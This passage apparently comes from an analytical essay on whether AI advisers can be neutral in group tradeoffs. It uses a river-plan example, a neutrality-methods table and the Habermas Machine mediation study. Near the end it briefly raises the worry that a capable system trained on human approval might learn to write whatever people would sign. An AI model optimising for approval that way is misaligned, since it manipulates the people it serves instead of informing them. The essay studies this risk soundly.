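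The economist Semih Koray proved a more general result in 2000. Among rules that treat all options alike and choose any option that everyone likes best, only dictatorships always choose themselves when people rank competing rules by their results.

Real groups often stop arguing about procedures, which suggests that the argument's fourth and fifth premises don't always hold. People agree more easily on a rule for a hundred future decisions than on a rule for a single dam, because they don't know who will benefit most over the hundred decisions. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students usually agreed on a rule for distributing income when they didn't know which income they would get. People also care about procedures for their own sake, and someone who loses a vote they consider fair may accept the result. Others follow the existing constitution because they would rather have an imperfect rule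 than fight over a new one.

These are facts about the people and institutions involved, and an AI can't create them by refusing to choose. Its report could make it harder to agree on a rule by showing everyone which rule benefits them. A group using a computed frontier would often do better to settle its procedure before anyone sees the results, although Boston shows that people who agree in advance may not feel bound by the outcome.

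### When moving a dispute is an improvement

Moving a dispute to another forum can be worthwhile even if it doesn't end the dispute. When neighbours take a quarrel to court, both can see the evidence, answer each other and appeal. Few people would object to this on the grounds that the neighbours still disagree.

If an AI chooses the river plan using weights hidden in its training, the fishers may not know that anyone has set a weight for their losses, let alone how to challenge it. A tradeoff-neutral AI would leave the choice to a council, so there can be a public meeting, a recorded vote and an election a few years later. Leaving the choice to the council is better if the people affected can see how it is made and object before it takes effect, and if a later decision can undo it.

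These conditions are hard to meet. Boston's parents stopped a timetable within 15 days of seeing it, and the lung network corrected its mistake within seven months. But a region can't easily undo a dam, and the power to reverse a decision can also protect people who were already doing well, as it did in Boston.

Consultation can also be slow. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, praises the public process that redesigned the American system for allocating kidneys. Patients and experts both had a say in that process, which took 20 years. A patient with failing kidneys might prefer a quicker decision by fewer people.

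The relocation argument refutes the claim that the designers of a tradeoff-neutral AI have stayed out of politics. It doesn't show that such an AI is useless or no better than one that makes the choice itself. If the designers care about leaving the decision to people, they also have to care about which people get it and whether those people have a reasonable way to decide.

### Neutral in what sense?

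An AI can easily be neutral in intent without being neutral in effect. *Neutrality of intent* means that nobody designed the AI to favour any stakeholder, and defenders might call it neutral on that basis. *Neutrality of effect* means that the AI's involvement doesn't help one stakeholder at another's expense. If the AI gives everyone the same 300-page report, and only the farmers can afford someone to study it, the report may help the farmers at others' expense even if the designers had neutral intentions.

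Advice can rarely achieve neutrality of effect. Suppose the region would have chosen P without the AI but chooses M after reading its report. The farmers lose 45 points, even if the report was honest. Almost any advice that moves a group along the frontier makes someone worse off. Advice avoids this if it changes nothing or leads only to Pareto improvements, such as the move from N to M, but an honest adviser can't guarantee that people will use information only in those ways.

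Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) add in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that both kinds of neutrality are hard to check, because nobody can fully know a designer's intentions or predict all the consequences of a design. They also argue that inaction tends to favour the stronger side. An AI that refuses to discuss the river while P is in force leaves the farmers with their favourite plan.

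Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they treat neutrality as a matter of degree and describe eight ways designers can approximate it. They judge each by whether it is useful, safe, clear, fair to different viewpoints, and respectful of users' control over what they see. The examples here apply these methods to the river.

| Method | Example | What it tends to sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The AI declines to discuss the plans | Usefulness, user control |
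| Avoidance | It explains how dams work | Clarity, user control |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents the case for every reasonable plan | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | It recommends P and labels the answer as biased | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | It gives farmers and fishers the same answer | User control |
| Reflective neutrality | It gives farmers an AI that shares the farmers' outlook | Safety, fairness |
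| System transparency | Its developer publishes its general biases | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | People can consult many AIs with different outlooks | Safety, clarity |

A tradeoff-neutral AI combines reasonable pluralism with uniform neutrality, so it shares their weaknesses, including the need to decide which views are reasonable. Fisher and colleagues warn that listing many views can overwhelm people, and that presenting them as equals can make a poorly supported one look credible. Even a plain fact can seem like a recommendation. If someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the AI replies that the current share is 30%, they may take 30% as the right answer. Telling the region which plan is already in force could have the same effect.

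Partial neutrality is still worth having. An AI that left out R would serve the fishers much worse than one that listed it in an awkward order. For many decisions, it may be enough if each stakeholder can find its preferred plan in the report, along with the losses it cares about and the assumptions behind the forecasts. There could still be a serious dispute about who decides, even if an AI met that standard.

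### An AI that helps people agree

Another approach is to have the AI look for something the group can agree on. The best-known example is the *Habermas Machine*, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested on British participants. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. It works like this:

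1. The members of a small group, usually five people, each write a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many statements that the group might endorse.
3. A second model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The program combines the predicted rankings using a voting method that prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.
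5. The members rank the leading statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The program then uses these to produce revised statements, and the members vote again.

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups. They gave one person in each group some training as a mediator and offered a generous bonus for statements that the others liked best. The others preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer, but they still received more support after the researchers adjusted for length. The mediators were not professionals, so this doesn't show that the machine is better than an experienced mediator.

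The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured this by the gap between the percentages of members on each side of an issue, which is 0 for an even split and 100 for unanimity. The gap grew by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions showed no such change. But in an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly when the human mediator's statement had won, so mediation in general may explain the change.

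On average, 29% of a divided group held the minority opinion, and the revised statements gave that opinion a weight of about 36%. But people's own views moved more often towards the majority, with majorities growing in 29–32% of discussions and minorities in 20–26%. Tessler and colleagues found no evidence that one-sided statements caused the shift. Still, a process can give a minority extra weight in the text and leave it with fewer supporters, which is another case where a neutral intent doesn't guarantee a neutral effect.

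Agreeing on a statement is also easier than agreeing on a plan. The farmers, the city and the fishers could all endorse "the river plan should protect livelihoods and share the costs fairly" and still want different plans (P, Q and R). Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a statement as a fair account of a "settled disagreement". Such a statement can be valuable before a negotiation, but the region would still have to choose which dam to build.

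If the machine did have to choose a plan, its voting method would matter. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* identifies it as the Schulze method, which ranks options by the strength of their majority victories, including indirect ones. For the river plans, the Schulze method ties P, Q and R and ranks M below them. The essay reports that an earlier version of the machine tried several other rules, including one that considered only the least satisfied person. That rule would pick M. An AI mediator can't avoid choosing a rule, because its designers have to build one in.

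Such an AI can't avoid modelling people either. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, the simulated election, in which a model predicts what each person will approve of, did the most to win the participants' support. It is also the part of the machine that would worry Kumar and Garrabrant most. The participants' approval was both the training target and the main measure of success, so a high rating is not a fully independent test.

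Outside judges gave a somewhat more independent assessment. They found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators', but no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the group's opinions. This is reassuring about the statements people saw, but it is weaker evidence about how a much more capable system might behave if it had learned to write whatever people would sign.

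Predictions may also be less accurate for some people, such as those who don't write in standard English, which would be like miscounting their ballots. The essay suggests showing participants the predictions so they can correct them. It also notes that the designers had no special method for making sure the drafts covered a representative range of views. If no draft mentions the fishers' catch, a fair vote among the drafts won't help them much.

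*Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, calls the experiment impressive but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships involved in democratic debate. The members of these groups never talked to each other, which may have made them more willing to say what they thought but gave them no chance to build the trust they might need to carry out a decision together.

It is also unclear how well the method would work for a whole region, since Tessler and colleagues tested groups of no more than five. The essay suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, combining the results in ten clusters of ten tables, and then combining the clusters. Residents could check the result at each stage. But if every stage followed the majority, a view could win with the support of only 216 of the 1,000 residents (six people at each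 of six tables in each of six clusters). A mediator that looks for common ground should do better. Even so, someone would have to decide who sits at which table, and that person would have some of the power of someone who draws electoral districts.
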